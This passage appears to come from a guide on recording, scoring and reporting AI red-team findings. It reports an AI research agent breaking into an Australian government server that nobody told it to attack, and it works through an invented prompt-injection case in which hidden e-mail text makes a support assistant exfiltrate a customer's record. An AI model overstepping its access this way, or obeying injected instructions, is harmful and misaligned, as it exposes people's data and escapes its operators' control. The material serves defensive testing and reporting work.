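| RAISE Act and SB 315 (72 hours) | 15 August | 26 | No. Neither law was in force, and nobody was hurt |
| Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 17 August | 24 | Possibly, if the breach was "serious" |
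| SB 53 (15 days) | 27 August | 14 | Probably not, for lack of injury or catastrophic harm |
| AI Act, Article 73 (15 days) | 27 August | 14 | No. The research agent was not a high-risk system, and the rules were not yet in operation |

The Code is the only one of these that plausibly applies, because OpenAI has signed it and the agent attacked a government server. OpenAI could argue that reading file names and aggregate statistics is not a *serious* breach, or that the model was an internal prototype it had never put on the EU market. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Code covers development before release and versions of a model with few or no safeguards.

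The CRA's reporting duty wouldn't have applied to OpenAI, because it falls on the manufacturer of the flawed product. If the portal ran on commercial software also sold in the EU, its maker might have had to report within 24 hours of learning about the attack. It is unclear whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as a "malicious actor". The duty also began only on 11 September, the day after OpenAI's e-mail.

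Even the shortest of these deadlines might not have helped Australia. The reports would have gone to Brussels, Sacramento, Albany or Springfield, and the rules in the table above don't require the company to tell the organisation whose server the agent entered. Only better monitoring of the agents, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

The notice also has to reach somebody who will act on it. Staff at Services Australia saw the e-mail during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, so it remained exposed for more than five days after OpenAI's warning. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. A law that sets a deadline for companies should also provide a contact point with staff on duty.

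OpenAI's case was a test, but Services Australia had never agreed to take part in it. In a similar case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. Calling such a run an "evaluation" describes the developer's intent and doesn't affect whether the target suffered an intrusion. A red team should check whether every system the agent touched was part of the test. If one wasn't, the team should treat the result as a possible incident and call the lawyers that day, without waiting to find out why the agent did it.

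Australia had no rule that required OpenAI to report the break-in. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that notification was at their discretion, and that they would welcome a legal duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that acceptance creates no duty yet and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

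The wording could affect red teams everywhere, because "misaligned behaviour" doesn't require harm or even a real target. If parliament adopts the phrase without a threshold, a company might have to report what its model did in a simulation.

### Should the law cover near misses?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's safeguards.

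The main argument for including near misses in reporting rules is that harm depends partly on luck. Medicare's statistics portal held no patient records, but an agent that behaved the same way on a hospital's server might have exposed thousands of them. Reporting a harmless case gives other developers a chance to learn from it before a similar one causes harm.

There are good arguments against reporting every test result. CAISI's public contest alone produced far more hijacking attempts than a regulator could read about. If companies had to report every successful attack, they could report fewer by testing less. The regulator would also hold a large file of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal. GovAI suggests piloting safe-harbour arrangements for companies that report early and candidly. This would reduce the incentive to test less, but it would not reduce the volume of reports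 or help keep the flaws secret.

These objections are much weaker if the duty covers only actions against real systems whose owners had not agreed to the test. AISI's July challenge produced only 19 such actions, which a regulator could handle. This narrower duty would have covered both the Medicare break-in and Mythos 5's attempted supply-chain attack, although neither did much damage.

It would leave out GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, even though a success rate over many runs is better evidence of how often a model oversteps than a single incident is. Scheduled reports, such as California's summaries and the Code's Model Reports, suit these results better because they have room to describe the test conditions, which a regulator needs to tell a dangerous model from a difficult test.

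## What does a complete finding record look like?

Nobody can complete a finding record on the first day. The tester who demonstrates an attack, the engineer who repairs the system and the lawyer who decides whether to notify anyone each know only part of what belongs in it. Testers can fill in the first seven fields below. The rest stay blank until somebody has scored the finding, repaired the system and tested the repair.

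| Field | What goes in it | Who relies on it most |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Product, model, release, test dates, and how the testers reached it | Vendor |
| Configuration | System prompt, tools, permissions, settings, and any safeguard the testers switched off | Engineer |
| Attacker's access | The accounts, information and write access that the attack needed | Whoever sets priorities |
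| Steps | The attack in general terms, with the working prompt in a restricted attachment | Engineer |
| Runs and successes | Both as whole numbers, for each session | Engineer, auditor |
| Judging method | What counted as a success, and who or what decided | Auditor |
| Labels | OWASP, ATLAS, CWE or hazard identifiers, each with its edition | Defenders who search old reports |
| Severity | The score, its scale and version, and all the inputs | Whoever schedules the repair |
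| Affected controls | The safeguards that should have prevented the harm, and whether they were active | Auditor |
| Fix | What the engineers changed, and what they rejected | Engineer |
| Owner | A named person for the repair, and another for any risk that remains | Auditor |
| Retest | Counts for the original attack and for variants, and the effect on ordinary tasks | Engineer, auditor |
| Disclosure status | Who knows, since when, what is public, and whether anyone came to harm | Vendor, regulator |

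### Details that go missing

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name is not enough to reproduce a flaw. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking, and people use it through a website, an API or another company's product. A developer needs to know the model, the version, how it was accessed, and the location, because local law may matter. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

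Success counts lose their meaning when testers combine results from different sessions. Srivastava and colleagues suggest repeating the test several times to get a rough benchmark. If the record has a line for each session, a reader can see whether the success rate differed between sessions, perhaps because the provider changed the model.

A complete record includes the judge's scoring scale and any cut-off for success, as well as the judge's name. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit, can score an answer as true or false or on a rating scale, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). If the judge gives ratings, the testers have to choose a cut-off, and a team that counts 3 or more out of 5 as a success will report a higher success rate than one that counts only 5.

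Severity scores are easy to misread without their scale. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested Meta's model Llama Scout and scored their worst finding 1.0, which is Critical on their scale but Low on the CVSS scale.

Organisations that receive reports also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is public or soon will be to decide what to handle first. Of the 12 systems, only those of the CERT Coordination Center and Google include this question.

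A blank field can mean that the answer is "none", that nobody knows, or that nobody looked. Researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from the same project, complained that some questions had no "unknown" option. A finding record needs "unknown" and "not tested" options, particularly for controls and earlier incidents.

### Existing forms and file formats

The consultation for FLARE-AI also showed why no form suits everybody. People who report flaws wanted a short form, and people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. The systems in the survey settle this very differently:

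| Reporting form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 |

A company can avoid the dilemma in its own records by requiring the first six fields before anyone starts work on a finding and the rest before anyone closes it.

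A finding record can borrow from OWASP's Top 10, NIST's AI 600-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, although none of them is a reporting form. OWASP supplies the category and its edition. NIST's suggested actions add the instructions the testers received and the risk that remains after the fix. The matrix adds the company responsible for each control. All three lack a place to record how often an attack succeeded, such as 18 times in 60 attempts.

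Software that exchanges findings needs a fixed format as well as a list of fields. The main candidates each cover part of the record:

- **FLARE-AI** produces JSON-LD, a text format that links field names to shared definitions so that another program can interpret them. Its workflow ends when the reporter downloads or sends the report, so the company has to track the repair elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues also caution that the tool does not format reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office.
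- **ATLAS** stores each case study as a series of steps. Every step has a number, a tactic, a technique, a description and a pointer to the next step. A red team can copy this structure for its attack chains, but it has to add the number of times each step worked.
- **CVE records** identify a product, its affected versions and usually a weakness. They have no dedicated field for a success rate or a system prompt.
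- **SARIF**, a format that code scanners use to export results, works best when a flaw is on a particular line of a file. A team can add custom fields for model settings and attempts, but other people's software won't know what they mean.

A company that uses one of these formats should therefore keep its own full record and export the relevant part.

Some commercial tools now generate much of the record. Dheekonda and colleagues describe software that logs every exchange with the target, from building the prompt to analyzing the response, and exports the evidence with severity ratings and framework labels. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and red-team tests, adds similar labels to the findings in its reports. Gautam explains in *Advancing AI Red Teaming* that these labels come from OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications and its 2026 list for agents. A company has to convert the LLM labels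 before copying them into a record based on the current LLM list. Gautam also writes that the EU's high-risk duties start in August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed them, so a record needs to include the date of each legal conclusion as well as the edition of the list behind each label.

### An invented case: the support assistant

Suppose a furniture shop in Ireland has an assistant that answers its support e-mail. The assistant starts whenever a message arrives, and it can look up customer records and send mail. Testers write to ask about a late sofa and add an instruction, in white text on a white background, to fetch another customer's record and send it to an address outside the shop.

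| Field | Entry at discovery |
|---|---|
| System and version | Support assistant, release 4.2, on a rented model (provider's full version name attached); tested through the support inbox on 5 and 6 October 2026 |
| Configuration | Copy of the live system with 500 invented customers; live system prompt and tools; no safeguard switched off |
| Attacker's access | Anyone who can send an e-mail and knows a customer's name. The shop had given the testers the list of tools |
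| Steps | Hidden instruction in a routine question; lookup of another customer; record sent to an outside address |
| Runs and successes | 18 of 60, or 30 per cent (95 per cent interval 19.9 to 42.5); 10 of 30 on the first day, 8 of 30 on the second |
| Judging method | Success means that the mail server's log shows the other customer's record leaving. Two testers checked every log |

In another seven runs, the assistant fetched the record but didn't send it. The testers counted these as failed attacks because no data left the shop. They noted them separately so that an engineer would know the model followed at least part of the instruction in 25 runs.

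The testers knew about the tools beforehand, but an outsider might be able to discover them. MITRE's ATLAS case study AML.CS0037 describes how researchers sent emails to a support inbox, worked out from the replies that an AI agent was reading it, and got the agent to reveal its tools. They then made it retrieve every record in the victim's customer database and email them the results. The case study is about a different product, so the shop should test whether its own assistant also reveals its tools.

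### Labelling the finding

The OWASP labels follow the path of the attack:

- **Entry point:** LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection, because the assistant obeyed text in a stranger's e-mail.
- **Enabling condition:** LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency, because it could read any customer's record and write to any address. Its job requires only the record of the customer who wrote in and a reply to that customer.
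- **Consequence:** LLM02:2026, Sensitive Information Disclosure, because personal data left the shop.

The testers add two entries from OWASP's list for agents. ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) applies because the sender replaced the assistant's task, and ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation) applies because the assistant used legitimate tools to do harm. They also consider ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse) but leave it out because here it would only repeat what is already recorded about permissions under LLM03:2026.

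The technique chain comes from MITRE's July 2026 release of ATLAS:

| Step | What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The testers hid the instruction in white text | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) |
| 2 | They sent it to the support inbox | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
| 3 | The message started the assistant, and the model followed the instruction | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) and Triggered (AML.T0051.002) |
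| 4 | The assistant fetched another customer's record | Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) |
| 5 | It mailed the record to the testers | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |

MITRE rates the technique in step 5 as Realized and the others as Demonstrated.

A careful tester could build a slightly different chain. In AML.CS0039, researchers put a malicious prompt in a support ticket, and an engineer's AI assistant later posted details of other tickets where the researchers could read them. MITRE labels that injection Indirect and adds AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) as a separate step. In AML.CS0037, MITRE labels the first successful injection Triggered and omits AML.T0053. The shop's record uses both labels, Indirect because the instruction arrived in outside content and Triggered because the e-mail's arrival set it off.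 It omits AML.T0053 because steps 4 and 5 already identify what each tool did.

The testers record the weakness as CWE-1427 leading to CWE-250. The application mixes a stranger's text with its own instructions, then acts with more privileges than the job requires. CWE-1427 fits because the shop built this assistant to take requests from whoever writes in, so the sender is effectively its user. It can be the wrong entry when the text comes from a third party. CWE-250 is more useful to the engineers because they can remove privileges but can't retrain the model.

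The ATLAS file has two version numbers, 6.0.0 for the file format and 2026.07 for the catalogue. The record should cite 2026.07, because that number identifies the descriptions the testers read.

### Scoring it

The testers choose the vector CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:N/VA:N/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N, which scores 6.9, or Medium. User Interaction is None because the assistant reads each message automatically. The customer database counts as a subsequent system because the shop's staff also use it. The testers rate its loss of confidentiality as High because the sender chose whose record to take and could repeat the attack for other customers. An analyst who counted only the one record might choose Low, which scores 6.3, also Medium.

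Attack Requirements has a larger effect. The testers chose Present because the whole confidence interval for the success rate is below one half, so the attack does not work in "most instances". The 30 per cent success rate keeps the finding out of the High band, where None would have put it with a score of 7.7. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who sent ten such e-mails would have a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one record. The shop decides to repair the flaw as quickly as a High finding and writes down why.

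The testers also calculate an AIVSS score. They give the assistant 1 for autonomy, language and non-determinism, 0.5 for tools, context and opacity, and 0 for the remaining four factors. The sum is 4.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 for a working exploit and no mitigation, the result is 6.9 + 3.1 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 8.3. A reader who sees 6.9 in one report and 8.3 in another needs both scales and their inputs to tell that the testers didn't revise their assessment.

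### Controls and the choice of fix

The finding tests three controls, which the record identifies by their ATLAS mitigation numbers:

| Control | State during the test | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to give a record only to the customer it describes (AML.M0021) | Active in the system prompt | It failed in 18 of 60 runs |
| Minimum permissions for an agent that serves many users (AML.M0026) | Missing | The assistant's account could read every record and write to any address |
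| Limits on tools after the model reads untrusted data (AML.M0030) | Missing | Nothing stopped the lookup or the message |

For a company that uses NIST's framework, the same evidence belongs under MEASURE 2.10, on privacy risk, and the repair under MANAGE 1.3.

AML.M0030 is the obvious fix, but the assistant would then save staff little work, because every message to a support inbox is untrusted and they would have to confirm every lookup and reply. An attacker may also get round such a limit by telling the model to wait. MITRE lists this technique as AML.T0094 and gives the example of a researcher's e-mail that told Google's Gemini to search the victim's files only after the victim made a new request.

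The engineers choose AML.M0026 and enforce it in the tools. The lookup tool now takes the customer's identity from the sender's address, regardless of the name the model supplies, and returns only that customer's record. The mail tool sends replies only to the address stored in the record. Both changes are necessary because, with the lookup change alone, an attacker could forge a customer's address and have that customer's record sent elsewhere. The mail change ensures that the reply goes to the real customer.

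A member of staff must first approve anything else, such as sending an address to a courier (AML.M0029). The drawback is that customers who write from a new address no longer get an automatic answer. In a set of 100 ordinary messages, the assistant now passes to staff six that it used to answer itself. The head of customer service, who owns the assistant, accepts this. A named engineer owns the repair.

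### Whom the shop tells

The shop sends the model's provider the working prompt, the model version and the counts. If the provider were OpenAI, the finding would fall short of the 50 per cent success rate that OpenAI's safety bounty requires, but the shop could still report it. If another company had supplied the lookup tool, the shop would tell that company that the tool accepted any customer's name. The shop doesn't ask for a CVE identifier, because it built the assistant for itself and no other company has a copy to update.

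All the customers in the test were invented, so the test exposed no personal data. But the live assistant had the same flaw, so the shop searches its mail logs back to the launch for any record that went to an address other than the customer's own. It finds none and writes down the date of the search and the period the logs cover. If it had found one, it might have had to notify the data-protection authority.

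### The retest

After the fix, the testers send the original message another 60 times, and no customer record leaks. In 23 of those runs, the model still requests the other customer's record, but the tool rejects the request. The finding record includes this count because it shows that the model is about as easy to trick as before.

The finding record lists 0 leaks in 60 runs. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 5 per cent. At that rate, someone who sent 20 e-mails would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a leaked record. To claim a rate under 1 per cent, the shop would need about 300 runs with no leaks, or about 475 runs if it had planned from the start to allow one leak.

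The testers also try to break the new rule directly. They forge a customer's address and add a different reply address. They write from an address that two customers share, hide the instruction in an attached image, and tell the model to wait for the next message. No record reaches anyone but its own customer. Because the shared address matches two records, the engineers make the lookup return neither in such cases and pass the message to staff.

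The testers mark the finding as fixed and add the original message to the tests that engineers run after every change to the model, the system prompt or either tool.

### The same finding for three readers

**For an engineer**
Hidden text in an incoming e-mail made release 4.2 of the assistant send another customer's record to an outside address in 18 of 60 runs, because the tools accepted any customer and recipient the model supplied. The new checks in the lookup and mail tools should stay, because the model still generated lookups for the wrong record in 23 of 60 runs after the fix.

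For an auditor, the finding is that the shop's rule that a customer's record goes only to that customer failed in 18 of 60 runs because it existed only as an instruction to the model. The shop now enforces the rule in its tools, and the retest found no leaks in 60 runs. By itself, that result supports a claim that the leak rate for this attack is below about 5 per cent.

**For a regulator**
In October 2026, a test with invented customers showed that a stranger could have used the shop's support assistant to get a customer's personal data. The shop has since fixed the flaw. A search of its mail logs back to the assistant's launch found no case of a real customer's record going to the wrong address.

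## How far can automatic mappings and crosswalks be trusted?

The furniture shop's testers labelled one finding by hand and had to choose between similar entries several times. When Dheekonda and colleagues used software to test Llama Scout, they had 573 findings after about three hours. Labelling them by hand at five minutes each would have taken almost 48 hours, so their software labelled them automatically.

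### How tools attach labels

A tool can fix the labels before the test starts. Dreadnode's *Compliance*, the documentation for the same software, explains that each type of attack carries a predefined set of labels, which the software applies to every finding that attack produces. In one type, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a second model keeps rewriting a prompt and drops the versions that do badly. If the goal is to reveal a system prompt, each finding gets four labels:

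- LLM07:2025, System Prompt Leakage
- AML.T0051.000, direct prompt injection
- the Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- "input manipulation" from Google's Secure AI Framework

These labels record what the tester was trying to do. If the hotel's testers had asked for the system prompt and the assistant had printed the staff rota instead, System Prompt Leakage would be the wrong label. Dreadnode says the finding's characteristics also affect the labels, which might correct the label in such a case, but it gives no example.

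Gautam describes software that cross-references a finding to NIST's framework and ATLAS only after HackerOne has accepted it, when somebody has already confirmed that the flaw exists. But the cross-references depend on the weakness category, so a wrong category can produce wrong entries in the other frameworks too.

A company can also have an analyst or a model read each result and choose the labels. This takes longer, but the labels then depend on what happened in the test. Dheekonda and colleagues write that users of the open-source tools PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo have to map findings to frameworks by hand. Dreadnode's product competes with all three, so a team should check each tool's current documentation before relying on that claim.

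Dreadnode's software doesn't label findings with CWE weaknesses. An attack tool records prompts and responses but usually doesn't have access to the code that connects the model to its tools.

### Dreadnode's labels compared with the catalogues

Two of the four ATLAS labels that Dheekonda and colleagues list, LLM Prompt Injection and LLM Jailbreak, match MITRE's July 2026 data file. The table shows the other two and three doubtful labels from the documentation.

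| Identifier | Where Dreadnode uses it | Dreadnode's name | Publisher's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0053 | Paper | Exploit LLM Plugin/Tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| AML.T0049 | Paper | Supply Chain Compromise | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| AML.T0048 | Documentation | Data Exfiltration | External Harms |
| ASI04 | Documentation | Insecure Data Handling | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
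| ASI05 | Documentation | Insecure Output Handling | Unexpected Code Execution |

The different name for AML.T0053 is harmless because both names describe much the same behaviour. The mistake with AML.T0049 matters more. MITRE's entry covers attacks on internet-facing programs, so a defender who looked up the number would inspect the web server and might never check where the model came from.

The documentation names AML.T0049 correctly but misnames AML.T0048, which covers harm outside the attacked system, such as financial loss. Dreadnode's names for ASI04 and ASI05 don't match OWASP's published list and may come from a draft of it.

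It is unclear whether the software attaches the wrong numbers or only the descriptions are wrong. None of the doubtful labels appears in the published Llama Scout results, but there Dheekonda and colleagues list the same five labels for the whole test, although the findings range from ransomware to a job description in gendered language. One of the labels, NIST's MEASURE 2.7, covers security and resilience, so it is a poor fit for a biased job description. The software also sorts findings by the tester's goal, which is more informative here than any of the five labels.

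Some of the labelled findings may not be successful attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues count 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals in 674 attacks. Full and partial jailbreaks make up 62 per cent of the attacks, but the paper reports a success rate of 85 per cent, which is the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks. The software rated 421 findings Medium or higher, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks, so the 152 it rated Low appear to be refusals. If so, about a quarter of the labelled findings are attacks that the model resisted.

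Human reviewers can change a finding's type and severity in Dreadnode's software, but Dheekonda and colleagues don't mention a way to correct the framework labels. They also don't report testing how accurate those labels are.

### Old identifiers that still look valid

OWASP says its 2026 Top 10 was downloaded more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. Tools take longer to change, and both Dreadnode and HackerOne describe labels from the 2025 edition. Four of the six OWASP categories that Dheekonda and colleagues list have different numbers in the 2026 edition.

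| Dreadnode's label | Meaning in 2025 | Same number in 2026 | Correct 2026 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency | LLM04 |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 becomes LLM03 |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation | LLM08 |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling | LLM06 |

Dreadnode gives the year, so its labels are correct as they stand. If someone copies the labels without the year, a program that checks for invalid labels won't flag the mistake, because every old number still exists.

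The links from ATLAS to ATT&CK have a similar problem. The July ATLAS file still links its Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005 in ATT&CK, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, explains that Stealth reuses the identifier TA0005, while Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112.

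The link works but leads to only part of the old tactic. It fits an attacker who hides an instruction in white text, but not one who changes an agent's configuration to switch off its security features, because disabling defences now belongs under TA0112. Elastic lets users map new or edited custom rules only to the April version. A company whose red team still uses the older version might find rules under TA0005 and conclude that it can detect a disabled safeguard, when those rules only detect hiding.

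At least one other link needs checking. ATLAS still links its Impersonation technique to ATT&CK's older entry, T1656, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists an impersonation entry among the techniques added in April. This suggests that MITRE replaced T1656.

Crosswalks can also omit links they should have, and these omissions are harder to notice than wrong links because the reader has nothing to follow. The same changelog includes a new technique for hiding malicious content in invisible characters, and the technique's description mentions prompt injections in e-mails. LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), the ATLAS entry that the furniture shop's testers used for white text, covers similar tricks but has no link to ATT&CK.

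### OWASP's crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (1 September 2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An earlier version, the *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, linked three lists to 17 frameworks. The current version includes ISO standards and the EU AI Act, so it can help a company with questions that the appendix to the Top 10 does not answer.

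Mapping 51 vulnerabilities to 25 frameworks means checking 1,275 combinations, each of which may involve several controls. At ten minutes per combination, checking them all carefully once would take more than 200 hours. Whenever a framework changes, someone has to recheck up to 51 combinations.

OWASP doesn't say on the crosswalk's page how many mappings a person has reviewed, so a reader can't tell from it whether an experienced auditor checked a particular link to an ISO control or nobody did. It would help if each mapping listed the reviewer's name, the date and the versions of both documents. Without those details, a mapping is a suggestion about where to look, and a company shouldn't cite it as proof that a control covers a finding.

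Even careful mappings can differ. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security that also uses OWASP's 2025 numbers, links Excessive Agency to CWE-862 (missing authorisation) and CWE-306 (missing authentication). MITRE uses "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges). Both choices are reasonable, because an agent may have too many privileges or its tools may fail to check who is asking. The furniture shop's engineers could choose CWE-250 only because they knew what their assistant's account was allowed to do.

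Singh and colleagues also link Prompt Injection to five CWE weaknesses and Misinformation to none. They explain that misinformation comes from the way models generate text, and that CWE has no direct equivalent. An empty cell in a mapping can therefore be correct, but software that requires a label in every field may fill it with a misleading one.

### Do people and models choose the same labels?

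We can trust a label more if two people who read the same finding would choose it independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, though, when one label is much more common than the rest. Suppose two analysts each label 90 of 100 findings as prompt injection and 10 as something else, and they agree on 88. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

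kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value is low because each analyst put 10 findings in the less common category, but only four findings were put there by both.

Two studies measured agreement on related material, but neither used red-team findings. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had a model sort 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix by what they do, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions. The model agreed closely with a human expert (kappa = 0.847). The article's higher figure of 0.924 is less informative because three of the four raters were runs of the same model.

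Voicu then compared the model's answers with those from a chain of two published crosswalks. They matched on only 7 of 11 controls, with a kappa of 0.463. The comparison doesn't show which set of answers was wrong, but a chain can lose accuracy at each step. If each crosswalk were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right only 64 per cent of the time. The share that matched in the test was also about 64 per cent, but 11 controls are too few to show what caused the mismatches.

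The model did worst on controls with similar wording but different functions, such as one that assesses a threat and one that resists it. It distinguished only three of eight such pairs. It also changed its answer in about a fifth of cases when Voicu reworded a control without changing its meaning. The sample was small, but it shows that a model can agree well with an expert overall and still fail on borderline cases, where testers most need help.

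A red team can run the same kind of test on its own labelling tool by giving it two versions of a finding. In the first, a hotel guest types an instruction to open the staff page. In the second, the same words appear in a hotel review. The ATLAS label should change from direct to indirect prompt injection. If the tool gives both versions the same label, it probably relies on the words "staff page" and ignores how the instruction reached the model.

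People disagree more when a label requires more judgement. In the review of language-model services by Zhou and colleagues, the first author classified all 120 studies and the second independently classified 30 of them. Kappa was 0.94 for the type of study but 0.71 for whether a defence had faced attackers who adapted to it. These two people were working on the same project, so analysts at different companies, with no shared rules for borderline cases, would probably agree less often on a finding's enabling condition.

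### What a coverage percentage hides

For each framework, Dreadnode shows the percentage of categories that a team has tested. Suppose a team tries one attack five times in each of OWASP's ten categories, and every attempt fails. Dreadnode would show 100 per cent coverage. But at 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the attack's success rate in each category is still about 45 per cent, because an attack that succeeds 45 per cent of the time would fail five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

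Even combined, the 50 attempts don't rule out a high success rate in one category. They suggest that the average rate across the ten categories is below about 6 per cent, but a product with a 45 per cent rate in one category and zero in the other nine would average only 4.5 per cent.

Each category also includes many different attacks, so a tester who types instructions into the hotel's chat window has covered Prompt Injection even if nobody tested instructions placed in a review.

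The coverage percentage also depends on which categories the software counts. Dreadnode's example for the OWASP list is "17% coverage (1/6 categories)", although the list has ten. Dheekonda and colleagues name only six OWASP categories, so the software may count only those. If so, a team could reach 100 per cent without testing data poisoning, output handling, embeddings or misinformation.

The documentation lists the four functions of NIST's framework as the categories. Almost any test counts as Measure, but no attack on a model can test Govern, which covers who in the company is responsible for what, so a percentage of these four functions is of very little use for judging the product.

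A table showing the number of different attacks, attempts and successes in each category, including untested categories, would be more useful than a progress bar.

### When automatic labels are worth using

Gautam argues that without shared labels, security and compliance teams reconcile findings with frameworks through inconsistent spreadsheets. Shared labels save work. They also make some mistakes easier to fix, because software tends to repeat the same mistake. If a tool's table gives the wrong number for supply-chain attacks, an engineer can correct the table and relabel every affected finding, whereas an analyst's mistakes may be scattered through the records. Relabeling works only if the company has kept the evidence behind each finding, and it doesn't correct reports that customers have already received.

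Automatic labels work well as an index. An auditor who searches for privacy findings can open each record and read what happened, so one wrong label wastes only a few minutes. A missing label is worse because the auditor may never see the record, so it helps to search the descriptions too.

Coverage figures are useful for finding gaps. An empty category means the team has recorded no test there, and Dreadnode sensibly advises more testing before deployment when coverage is low. But high coverage doesn't justify concluding that the product is ready.

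A person should check the label whenever something depends on it, such as a legal deadline, a repair by another company or a claim to a customer. Dreadnode suggests exporting its compliance data as evidence of adversarial testing for the EU AI Act. The records can show that a test took place, but their labels don't prove that the product meets the Act's requirements. Gautam cautions that HackerOne's mappings are not a certification and don't guarantee compliance.

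Checking a few labels is not enough for a large set of findings. If a reviewer checks 30 labels at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, which would mean more than 50 wrong labels among the 573 findings in the Llama Scout test. Voicu recommends a sample that covers every category, because a random sample will consist mostly of findings from the common categories. A team with limited time can check every label on its most severe findings and in its rarest categories, then sample the rest.
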